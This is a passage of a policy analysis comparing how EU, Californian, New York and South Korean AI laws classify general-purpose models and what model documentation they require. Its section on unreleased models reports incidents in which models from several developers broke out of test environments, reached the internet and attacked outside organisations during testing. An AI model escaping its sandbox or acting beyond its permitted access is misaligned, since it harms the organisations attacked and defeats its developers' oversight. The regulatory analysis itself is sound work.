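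Most duties of the systemic-risk class could cover bias, according to an analysis by Röttger and colleagues of the third draft of the Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which providers can show that they comply with the Act. The four risks singled out in the draft all came from advanced capabilities, and discrimination and harm to democratic processes were on a secondary list for providers to consider. Some duties, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, have little to do with bias. Most were general enough to apply to it, however, and a provider could include bias tests in the required risk report. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the duties "seem compatible" with risks from reach.

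That is a rather weak endorsement. If a model were in the class only because it was popular, its provider could write at length about weapons and cyberattacks, which the model could barely help with, and say little about bias. If the Commission ever designates a model for its reach, it should also say which harms it expects the provider to assess.

User numbers also don't reflect the risk that comes from where a model is used. A model that helps run hospitals or power grids might have a few hundred users and still do great harm if it failed. Röttger and colleagues leave such cases out of their study, and the EU's rules on high-risk systems cover some of them.

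### Developer size

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold mainly have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

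The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that amendments replace the spending test with California's revenue threshold and set the start date to 1 January 2027.

The difference between spending and revenue matters for new companies. At the speeds given earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 140 million chip-hours, which costs about $280 million at $2 an hour. A start-up can raise this from investors before it has sold anything, so a spending test would cover it and a revenue test would not. A revenue test is easier to check, since companies already keep audited accounts, and it spares firms that might struggle to pay for the heavier duties. But investors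 who can fund such a training run could presumably also fund a safety team.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies its main safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. A separate category, "high-impact AI", depends on use and includes hiring, lending and healthcare. A lesser duty, to appoint a representative in the country, applies to foreign companies based on their size and reach, for example if they average a million Korean users a day.

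The American state laws face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 applies unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. A developer in either state should check for such a federal law or court ruling before relying on the thresholds above.

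Some people would go further than California and regulate companies instead of models, partly because it is often hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Developers merge models, shrink them and train them on one another's outputs, and the European Commission admits the difficulty in its guidelines. A company is much easier to identify. Many safeguards also belong to the company, including its security, its testing procedures and its rules on what staff may do with an unreleased model. A rule for companies would also cover a small, cheap and very capable model from a leading developer, which a compute threshold could miss.

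Company-wide rules based on developer size work badly for models that leave the company's control. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a start-up's model is as dangerous as an identical one from a large company. Such rules are also a poor basis for model documentation. Someone building a CV tool needs to know how the model inside it treats people with career gaps, and they won't find that in a description of the developer's safety procedures. Company-wide rules are therefore better as an addition to model-level documents than as a replacement.

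### How a model enters and leaves the EU class

The procedure is in the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, and the Commission's guidelines fill in the details.

1. **Notification.** A provider that expects its model to cross 10^25 FLOP notifies the Commission within two weeks.
2. **Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished, and advises providers to add details such as the model's design, training data and tools. Before it rejects the arguments, it has to show the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond.
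3. **Designation.** The Commission can put a model in the class itself. It may do so because the provider failed to notify, or because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models under Annex XIII.
4. **Alerts.** The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission then decides whether to designate it.
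5. **Reassessment.** After six months, the provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to look again. It needs objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before it can ask again.
6. **Publication.** The Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

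When a provider's duties begin depends on how its model entered the class. A provider that should have notified the Commission is bound from the moment its model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for not doing so. A provider whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII is bound only from the day it learns of the decision. So the provider of a very popular model below the compute threshold risks nothing by waiting for the Commission to act.

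After a successful rebuttal, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, and the Commission can still designate the model later because of its reach.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or published the list. In September, it would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) in the German trade publication KIberblick. Outsiders therefore have to guess which models are in the class. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups complain that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.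 Publishing the list would be a cheaper first step, because researchers and competitors could then point out models that seemed to be missing.

### Unreleased models

In the summer of 2026, several models caused harm before their release. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

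The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

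It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act still applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Lawyers quoted in October took this to mean that the Act does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on sale.

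The Commission, by contrast, told Soares that providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This fits the notification rule, which can require a provider to contact the Commission before training begins. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report, required under the Act, about an incident in May in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. This implies that the Act covers incidents during testing.

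The European Commission's reading is fairly convincing for a model that the provider later sells in the EU, because the provider then has to comply for the model's whole life, including the months of testing. It is harder to apply to an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, because such a model may never become a general-purpose model in the legal sense. But the Commission can regard even such a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that maintains the code of a public chatbot might well qualify, while one that is only being tested for hacking ability probably would not.

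Even where the law applies, the Commission's strongest powers are of limited use. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can't withdraw one that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses another one. Evaluation is more promising, since *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can examine models before release. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

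California avoids part of this problem because SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The law's rules for the biggest developers also cover risks from using models inside the company. In Europe, a cautious provider should open its risk file when pre-training starts and record test incidents in it, whatever the outcome of the inquiry.

### Four models under the rules

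Suppose that four companies offer the following models in all of these places, and that none has trained anything larger:

- Model A took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has few users.
- Model B took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and has 50 million users.
- Model C took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has revenue of $40 million.
- Model D is a version of A that another company fine-tuned with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | South Korea |
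|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Presumed systemic-risk; the provider must notify but can contest | Not covered | Not covered | Below the compute threshold |
| B | Ordinary general-purpose model unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Below the compute threshold |
| C | Presumed systemic-risk | Covered, with the lighter duties | Below the revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Above the compute threshold; further conditions apply |
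| D | Depends on whether the company knows A's training compute | Not covered | Not covered | Below the compute threshold |

A's provider has a reasonable chance of getting A removed from the systemic-risk class. Grok-3 had already used about fifteen times as much compute in early 2025, and A may do no better on benchmarks than Llama 3.1 405B did in the JRC exercise. Having few users doesn't help in itself, because the compute presumption doesn't depend on the number of users. Until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, all the systemic-risk duties apply.

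B gets the lightest treatment of the four, although it affects far more people than A. Its 50 million users count under Annex XIII, but they don't trigger the presumption about reach unless at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU also have access. The proposal by Röttger and colleagues would put B well into the range where reach matters. B might also be very capable, as DeepSeek-V3 was with about the same compute.

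C shows how much a developer's duties depend on revenue in the United States. The EU ignores revenue when it classifies a model, so a company with $40 million in sales has the same class of duties as Google. In California, the same company avoids the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. New York's original spending test would probably have covered it in full.

D is the strangest case because the company's obligations can depend on whether A's developer publishes its training compute, even though the model is the same either way. A third of A's training compute is 10^25 FLOP, and the fine-tuning used half of that, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the EU's one-third rule the company isn't the provider of a new model. If A's developer keeps its figures secret and the company can't estimate them, the fallback limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies instead. The fine-tuning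 exceeds that limit, so the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission.

Anyone planning to fine-tune a large model on this scale should therefore ask the original developer for its training compute in writing. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead of compute. That would at least give D the same answer in both cases, but D would have to test both models.

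### A class based on risk itself

Compute, benchmark scores, user numbers and revenue are all proxies for risk. A law could try to avoid relying on them by requiring the provider to assess the model's risk directly and putting the model in the more strictly regulated class if the assessed risk is high enough.

A thorough risk assessment is one of the main duties of the heavier class, but a regulator would need that assessment to know whether the provider had to do one. If only worried providers did one, the class would consist of the most conscientious companies, and a careless company could stay out by not assessing its model. Requiring one from every provider would defeat much of the purpose of the heavier class, because a small developer would have to do the expensive part of the work just to show that it was exempt.

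Safeguards create a similar loop. Suppose a model could help a beginner attack a power grid, but its provider's filters block nearly all such requests. If the class depended on the remaining risk, the model would leave it. The provider would then have no duty to maintain the filters, and if it removed them, the model would belong in the class again. This is a good reason for the Commission's refusal to exempt models because of their safeguards. A risk-based class would have to use the risk before safeguards, which is close to measuring dangerous capabilities.

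*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, examines standard safety tests. Such tests could make the assessment cheaper. But a model may do well on them because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. To classify the model, the regulator would want results from a version that does not refuse such requests, and usually only the developer has one.

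A workable compromise would be to assess risk in two stages. Providers above a fairly low compute or user threshold would run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities and bias, with safeguards switched off. Only models with worrying results would go on to the full assessment. This would bring in models like B, which the current rules can easily miss, and might release A without a long legal argument. The first stage would still use compute or user numbers as a substitute for measured risk.

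Classifying models by capability would also depend more on the provider's honesty than classifying them by training compute. Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute to within about a factor of two, but they have no comparable way to check a company's report that its model, without safeguards, failed to help with an attack, unless the regulator can get access to that version and repeat the test.

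## What existing laws require the document to contain, and who may read it

In the EU, the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must write one set of documents for regulators and another for downstream developers. The only description of the model it must publish is a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties apply to models released since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

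### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the regulators' file must contain. Every provider has to describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the model
- the release date, methods of distribution and licence
- the architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
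- the tools and instructions that a developer needs to build the model into a product
- the design of the model and its training, with the reasons for the main choices
- the data, including its sources, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and any checks for unsuitable material or bias
- the training compute and training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption

The amount of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile, so a small developer can write less.

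The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* has a shorter list of required information for downstream developers. It leaves out design choices, training compute, energy use and bias checks, and adds practical details such as software versions and maximum input length. Article 53 also requires this documentation to give downstream developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own legal duties.

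Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items for systemic-risk models. First, the provider must describe its evaluations in detail, including the results, the measures used and how it looked for limitations. Second, where applicable, it must describe its adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and any later training to change the model's behaviour. Third, also where applicable, it must explain how the software components around the model fit together.

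### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI in one form. Companies that have signed the Code don't have to use the form, but they have to record all the information it covers. Downstream developers should receive the information meant for them without asking, while officials have to request theirs.

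| Item | Downstream developers, unasked | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, release dates, any earlier model it was built on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Range | Two significant figures | Range |
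| Instructions, hardware and software for integration | Yes | No | No |
| Types and sources of data, cleaning methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
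| Energy used in training, compute needed to run the model | No | Yes | Yes |

National authorities must request information through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the requester's task. A typical case would be a national authority checking a CV-screening tool that one company built on another company's model. Signatories must keep the form up to date and store old versions until ten years after the model's release.

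A provider that hasn't signed the Code has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares what the provider does with what the Code requires, and warns that such providers may receive more requests for information.

### The items with ethical content

Only a few of the form's fields have much to do with ethics. In the field for the acceptable use policy, the provider links to its policy or states that it has none. In the field for the model's uses, the provider lists either intended or prohibited uses in about 200 words. It can complete this field by listing only translation, programming and customer support, without mentioning hiring.

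The bias field is for "any methods implemented in data acquisition or processing, if any" to deal with bias in the training data. The suggested length is again 200 words. A provider could say that it balanced the number of texts about men and women without reporting whether the finished model treats men and women differently. The developer of the CV tool probably needs information about bias more than anyone who reads the form, but it doesn't automatically get even this much.

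Downstream developers can, however, ask for more information. Signatories have to give them whatever else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The developer of a hiring tool should therefore ask for bias test results in writing before choosing a model. Providers can still refuse to hand over trade secrets.

The field on unsuitable data has a suggested length of 400 words, twice that of the bias field. It covers methods for finding illegal content, sexual images of children, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider may not lawfully use.

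Energy used in training is the only ethical item that providers report as a number. They report it in megawatt-hours and can estimate it from the hardware. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used 16,384 chips, each of which draws up to 700 watts. At that power, the chips would use about 18,000 megawatt-hours over the 67 days estimated earlier, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a cloud company withholds the data a provider needs, the provider can write "N/A" but should explain what is missing.

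The energy used to run the model depends on the hardware and software of whoever runs it. The form therefore has a field for the computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Providers choose the task, which makes their figures hard to compare. The Commission can set a common method, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted on one.

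### What the form leaves out

The form has no fields for test results, known harms, the people those harms might affect, how likely they are, or what the provider has done about them since collecting the data. A provider could complete every field without stating that the model sometimes invents facts.

This is odd because Article 53 requires every provider's technical file to include "the results of its evaluation", and Annex XI limits only the detailed description of evaluations to systemic-risk models. A completed form may therefore fall short of the Act, and the European Commission states in the Code that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A careful provider would attach its test results and a list of known limitations to the form.

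Data protection also gets little space. Providers tick a box if they trained on user data, but there is no field for a data protection impact assessment, the analysis that EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) criticise the Commission's guidance for general-purpose models for concentrating on data sources and copyright. Their open-source templates have fields for both the use of user data and the impact assessment. They designed the templates mainly for AI systems with a known purpose, but a provider could easily add these two fields to the form.

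### The open-source exemption

Providers of some open models don't have to prepare either set of documents, but this exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about that data.

The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.1 models has such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so even the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, although it is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

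To keep the exemption, the provider also can't charge for access. Hosting the model only on its own website and showing advertisements there counts as charging, and so does collecting users' personal data, unless the provider needs the data purely for security. Optional paid support is allowed. The licence can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

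In return, the provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, which must at least cover the model's "capabilities, and limitations". The form for other models has no field for these. Downstream developers can test an open model as much as they like, and they may learn more about bias that way than from 200 words by the provider. But they lose the right to documents on the types and sources of the data and how the provider cleaned it, and a small company may not be able to afford thorough tests.

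### The safety report for systemic-risk models

For systemic-risk models, the Code adds a much more demanding document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model, without waiting for a request. The European Commission allows redactions in the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires them.

In the report, the provider must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin it left, and what could make that judgement wrong. It must also state who decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced that decision. The provider must estimate each systemic risk and compare the risk that remains with safeguards in place to what the model can do when testers try to bring out its full abilities. It must describe every safety measure and its limitations.

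The provider must report all relevant test results and how it ran the tests, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can use these samples to check whether the model's answers were serious attempts, misreadings of the task or refusals. The provider must also attach any independent evaluators' reports it is free to share or, if no independent evaluators took part, justify their absence.

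The report also includes the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the hidden text the model receives before a conversation starts). Finally, it outlines the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Signatories must update the report when something undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. They generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Small companies can give less detail.

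A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days after release if it submits an interim version on time. The interim version gives the reasons for releasing the model but needn't contain the test results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

The public gets a summary at most. Signatories publish one only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they don't need to publish one if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. The summary must describe, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

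### California and New York

California puts much more emphasis on publication. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. For smaller developers, the report needs only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on use, so it can leave out risks and mitigations.

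Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. These summaries can go into an ordinary system card. The framework is a separate, company-wide public document that describes how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies mitigations, protects unreleased models and manages risks from using its own models internally. So large developers have to report on risks for each model, but much of what they write about mitigations may describe procedures.

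The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or escape human control. A model that led thousands of employers to reject qualified applicants wouldn't meet this definition. The law also doesn't require anything on bias, privacy or energy use.

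New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires nearly the same contents as California's. Unlike California's, it requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, whereas California lacks broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's documents could therefore become more detailed than the law itself suggests.

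In both states, large developers also send the government confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months by default, though a developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and one in New York can do so with the department's agreement. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so journalists can't request them.

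New York also requires large developers to provide a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the statement's contents, which include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The statement helps officials find the right person after an incident, but it contains nothing about the model's risks.

### South Korea and the OECD

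South Korea requires separate documents for the most advanced systems and for sensitive uses, and a system can need both. For the first group, Baker Botts describes a draft government notice on identifying, assessing and reducing risks and managing incidents. Developers would submit their results to the government within three months of confirmation that the rules apply to their system, and then every year. They would have one month to report a major change or new risk and seven days to report a serious incident.

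In South Korea, businesses that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring must also inform the public, mostly about their procedures. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft rules required them to post the main points of their risk management plan, how they explain the system's results, how they protect users, and the name of the person in charge. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they must keep records of their safety measures and try to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the AI in a product.

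*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, argues that the law burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". The criticism seems fair for the public notices, since a company can have an excellent plan and still have a discriminatory product. It is less convincing for the most advanced systems, whose developers would have to submit the results of their risk assessments.

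In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary scheme for reporting on it. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how the company identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and invests in safety research.

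These questions are mainly about procedures, and a company answers them for its whole organisation. It can complete the questionnaire without giving a test result for any particular model. The answers are useful for comparing how companies work, but a downstream developer choosing between two models from the same company would learn very little from them.

### The dispute over publication

Competition is one of developers' two main reasons for keeping parts of their documentation private. Giulia Maienza, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI company's advantage often lies more in how it trained its system than in its source code. Developers therefore rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, so a company that publishes its training method can't then use trade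 secret law to stop competitors from using it.

A competitor who knew that Meta's chips had used 18,000 megawatt-hours could estimate the training compute. Meta would have a good reason to withhold energy figures if it hadn't already published the model's size and the amount of training data, from which anyone can calculate the compute.

The other reason is safety. If a provider published the exact prompts that got past its filters, attackers could use them before it fixed the filters. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone planning a real one.

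Supporters of publication answer that when only the company and a regulator can read a document, finding its mistakes depends heavily on those two. Outside researchers may notice a badly designed test, and customers may know about a harm that the provider never thought of. The California legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reports were consistent and sufficient to protect the public. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety and accountability. The public can hold developers to account only if the published information is specific enough to check.

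Some critics think that secrecy hampers regulators too. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this favours companies, because officials must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary" while a company can often block access just by claiming confidentiality. The problem is probably smaller for systemic-risk models whose providers have signed the Code, since those providers promise the AI Office an almost unredacted report. It is more serious for national authorities, which see only what they can justify requesting, and for downstream developers, who can't easily tell whether a claim of trade secrecy is genuine.

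The case for secrecy also varies a lot by item. Instructions for making a weapon should stay private, and a company understandably wants to hide its exact mix of training data. But publishing the finding that a model ranks CVs with career gaps 5% lower would reveal almost nothing to competitors about how to train a model, and it wouldn't help attackers. Providers should publish results like this by default, even though no law described here clearly requires them to.

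### What redaction costs the reader

In California and New York, a developer can redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to send the full version to the state.

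Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law that went further. It would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and an independent auditor to check compliance every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law has no third-party audit, so an outside reader who suspects that a redaction hides bad news can't count on an auditor having seen the original.

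The EU Code is looser about the public summary, because it doesn't require providers to mark what they removed or give reasons. But the AI Office has the full report, so at least one outsider can compare the two versions.

Large developers can also avoid the American rules on redaction, because they have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and don't need to redact details they left out of the summary. Suppose a developer writes that its model "did not reach our threshold for cyberattacks". Readers can't tell how many tasks the test included, how many attempts the model had, or whether testers switched off the safeguards. A model that completes 8% of tasks with one attempt at each could complete 40% with twenty, and the published sentence might be true of both results.

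Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's law provides no way to enforce this ban. A vague summary is therefore fairly safe for the developer, as long as nothing in it is clearly untrue.

A provider can withhold dangerous details and still publish information that readers can judge. For the cyberattack test, it could publish the number and general type of tasks, the attempts allowed, the success rate with and without safeguards, and the threshold it set beforehand. It could withhold the tasks and the model's answers, state that it had done so, and name the regulator or outside evaluator who had seen them.

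## Choosing the ethical criteria

The legal minimum leaves nearly all the ethical content to the provider, so the writer has to decide which values to cover and what to report about each. Most of the work in choosing criteria is turning a broad value such as fairness, which can't be checked directly, into specific questions that a provider can test. For example, a provider can measure how often the model answers correctly in Swahili and in English, or whether it ranks a CV lower when the only difference is a career gap.

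### A list of 43 requirements

Puhlfürß and colleagues have already collected much of the source material. They started with 26 guidelines on AI ethics: an EU checklist and 25 academic papers drawn at random from 83 that met their selection criteria. They added three documentation templates: the 2019 model card, IBM's FactSheets and a University of Bristol template on explaining a model's decisions. Finally, they read three earlier studies of model cards and ten cards on Hugging Face. Five of the cards came from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on the site in early 2025.

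From these they compiled 43 requirements under four principles.

| Principle | Topics | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy; safety and security; auditability | 12 |
| Transparency | Communicating capabilities; explainability; traceability | 12 |
| Empowerment | User autonomy; consent and control; liability | 10 |
| Beneficence | Fairness; benefit to society; the environment | 9 |

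Each topic has a guiding question. For consent and control, the question is how developers respect the authority of the people whose data they used. One requirement is to explain how those people can see, change or delete their data.

Of the 43 requirements, 34 begin with "Explain", so a provider can meet most of them by describing a procedure without giving results. A writer who uses the list has to add the evidence that would count as an answer.

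Coverage of the 43 requirements falls steeply from the guidelines to actual model cards. The guidelines together cover almost all of them, and the EU checklist alone covers 34. IBM's template covers 24, the 2019 model card 20 and the Bristol template 6. The five praised cards together met 13 requirements and the five trending cards met 11. Some of these requirements were the same, so the ten cards together met 15.

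All ten cards included some information on the quality of the data, training or results. Nearly all listed intended uses, and most explained how to run the model. All ten also linked to further documentation, which the researchers included in their criteria although they concede that it isn't an ethical requirement. Only one card reported on an audit.

No card met any requirement on explainability or user autonomy. None explained how the developer protected the privacy of people in the training data, how someone could contest a harmful output, or what trade-offs the developer had made. Almost all the praised cards discussed bias, but none described a method for detecting it.

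Ten cards is a small sample. If a quarter of all cards covered user autonomy, a random ten would still miss it about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The earlier studies of many more cards did find some of the missing items, such as carbon footprints in 15 cards. Puhlfürß and colleagues also recorded each requirement only as present or absent, so a single sentence counted as much as a page of test results. All ten cards describe downloadable models, and at least one of these, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, isn't general-purpose. The study is therefore weak evidence about the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The list is more useful for choosing criteria than the coverage figures are.

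### The EU and UNESCO checklists

The EU checklist is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up. It has seven headings, from human oversight to accountability, and is particularly good on how AI affects its users. Developers have to consider whether people might rely on a system too much, grow attached to it or become addicted. They also have to consider whether they have consulted the affected communities about the right definition of fairness.

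Many of the questions begin with "Did you", and a company can answer them with just "yes". The panel meant them to prompt reflection inside the company, which is reasonable but doesn't help outside readers much. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* describes the online version's results as confidential, so users needn't show anyone their answers.

The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is a form for public officials who buy AI systems. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed form. Officials first state why they need AI and whether anyone could use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance. Then they work through the ethical principles one at a time. Some questions require a result. For example, officials must state whether accuracy differed between groups and describe any difference.

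UNESCO suggests that officials send parts of the form to the companies bidding for the contract. A company that sells a CV tool would then need answers from the provider of the model inside it, so providers have a good reason to choose criteria that match the form.

ALTAI is better for finding topics, and UNESCO's form is better for wording questions. Both are for whole systems, so a model provider can't answer everything in them. Puhlfürß and colleagues considered organising their own list around ALTAI, but found it incomplete and thought its heading on human oversight overlapped with others.

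None of the 43 requirements in their list, however, concerns the pay or working conditions of people who label training data or moderate content. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of models that write code, uses 20 criteria for ethical sourcing, which include labour protections as well as energy use and pollution.

### Four tests for keeping a criterion

Combining these sources would produce well over a hundred questions. A criterion deserves a place in the document if it passes four tests:

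1. It concerns the model, and not only a product built on the model.
2. Evidence can answer it.
3. Some reader can act on the answer.
4. It does not repeat another criterion.

Puhlfürß and colleagues left out accessibility because it depends on the product around the model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, similarly distinguish properties that a developer can often assess without knowing the application, such as energy use or leaks of personal data, from effects on society that depend on how people use the model. They put bias in the first group. The harm from bias depends on the use, but skewed associations in the model are still a useful warning to downstream developers.

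Some questions about a product can be turned into questions about the model. For example, a bank decides whether its staff may overrule a tool that ranks CVs, but the model's provider can test whether the model changes its ranking when a recruiter corrects it. A provider that also sells its own chatbot should keep the original product questions for the system card.

Because answers need evidence, the criteria should exclude questions such as what good the model will do for society, which is one of the 43. Before release, a provider can only list the benefits it hopes for, which is roughly what two of the praised cards did. If a test exists but the provider hasn't run it, the criterion should stay, with "not tested" as the answer.

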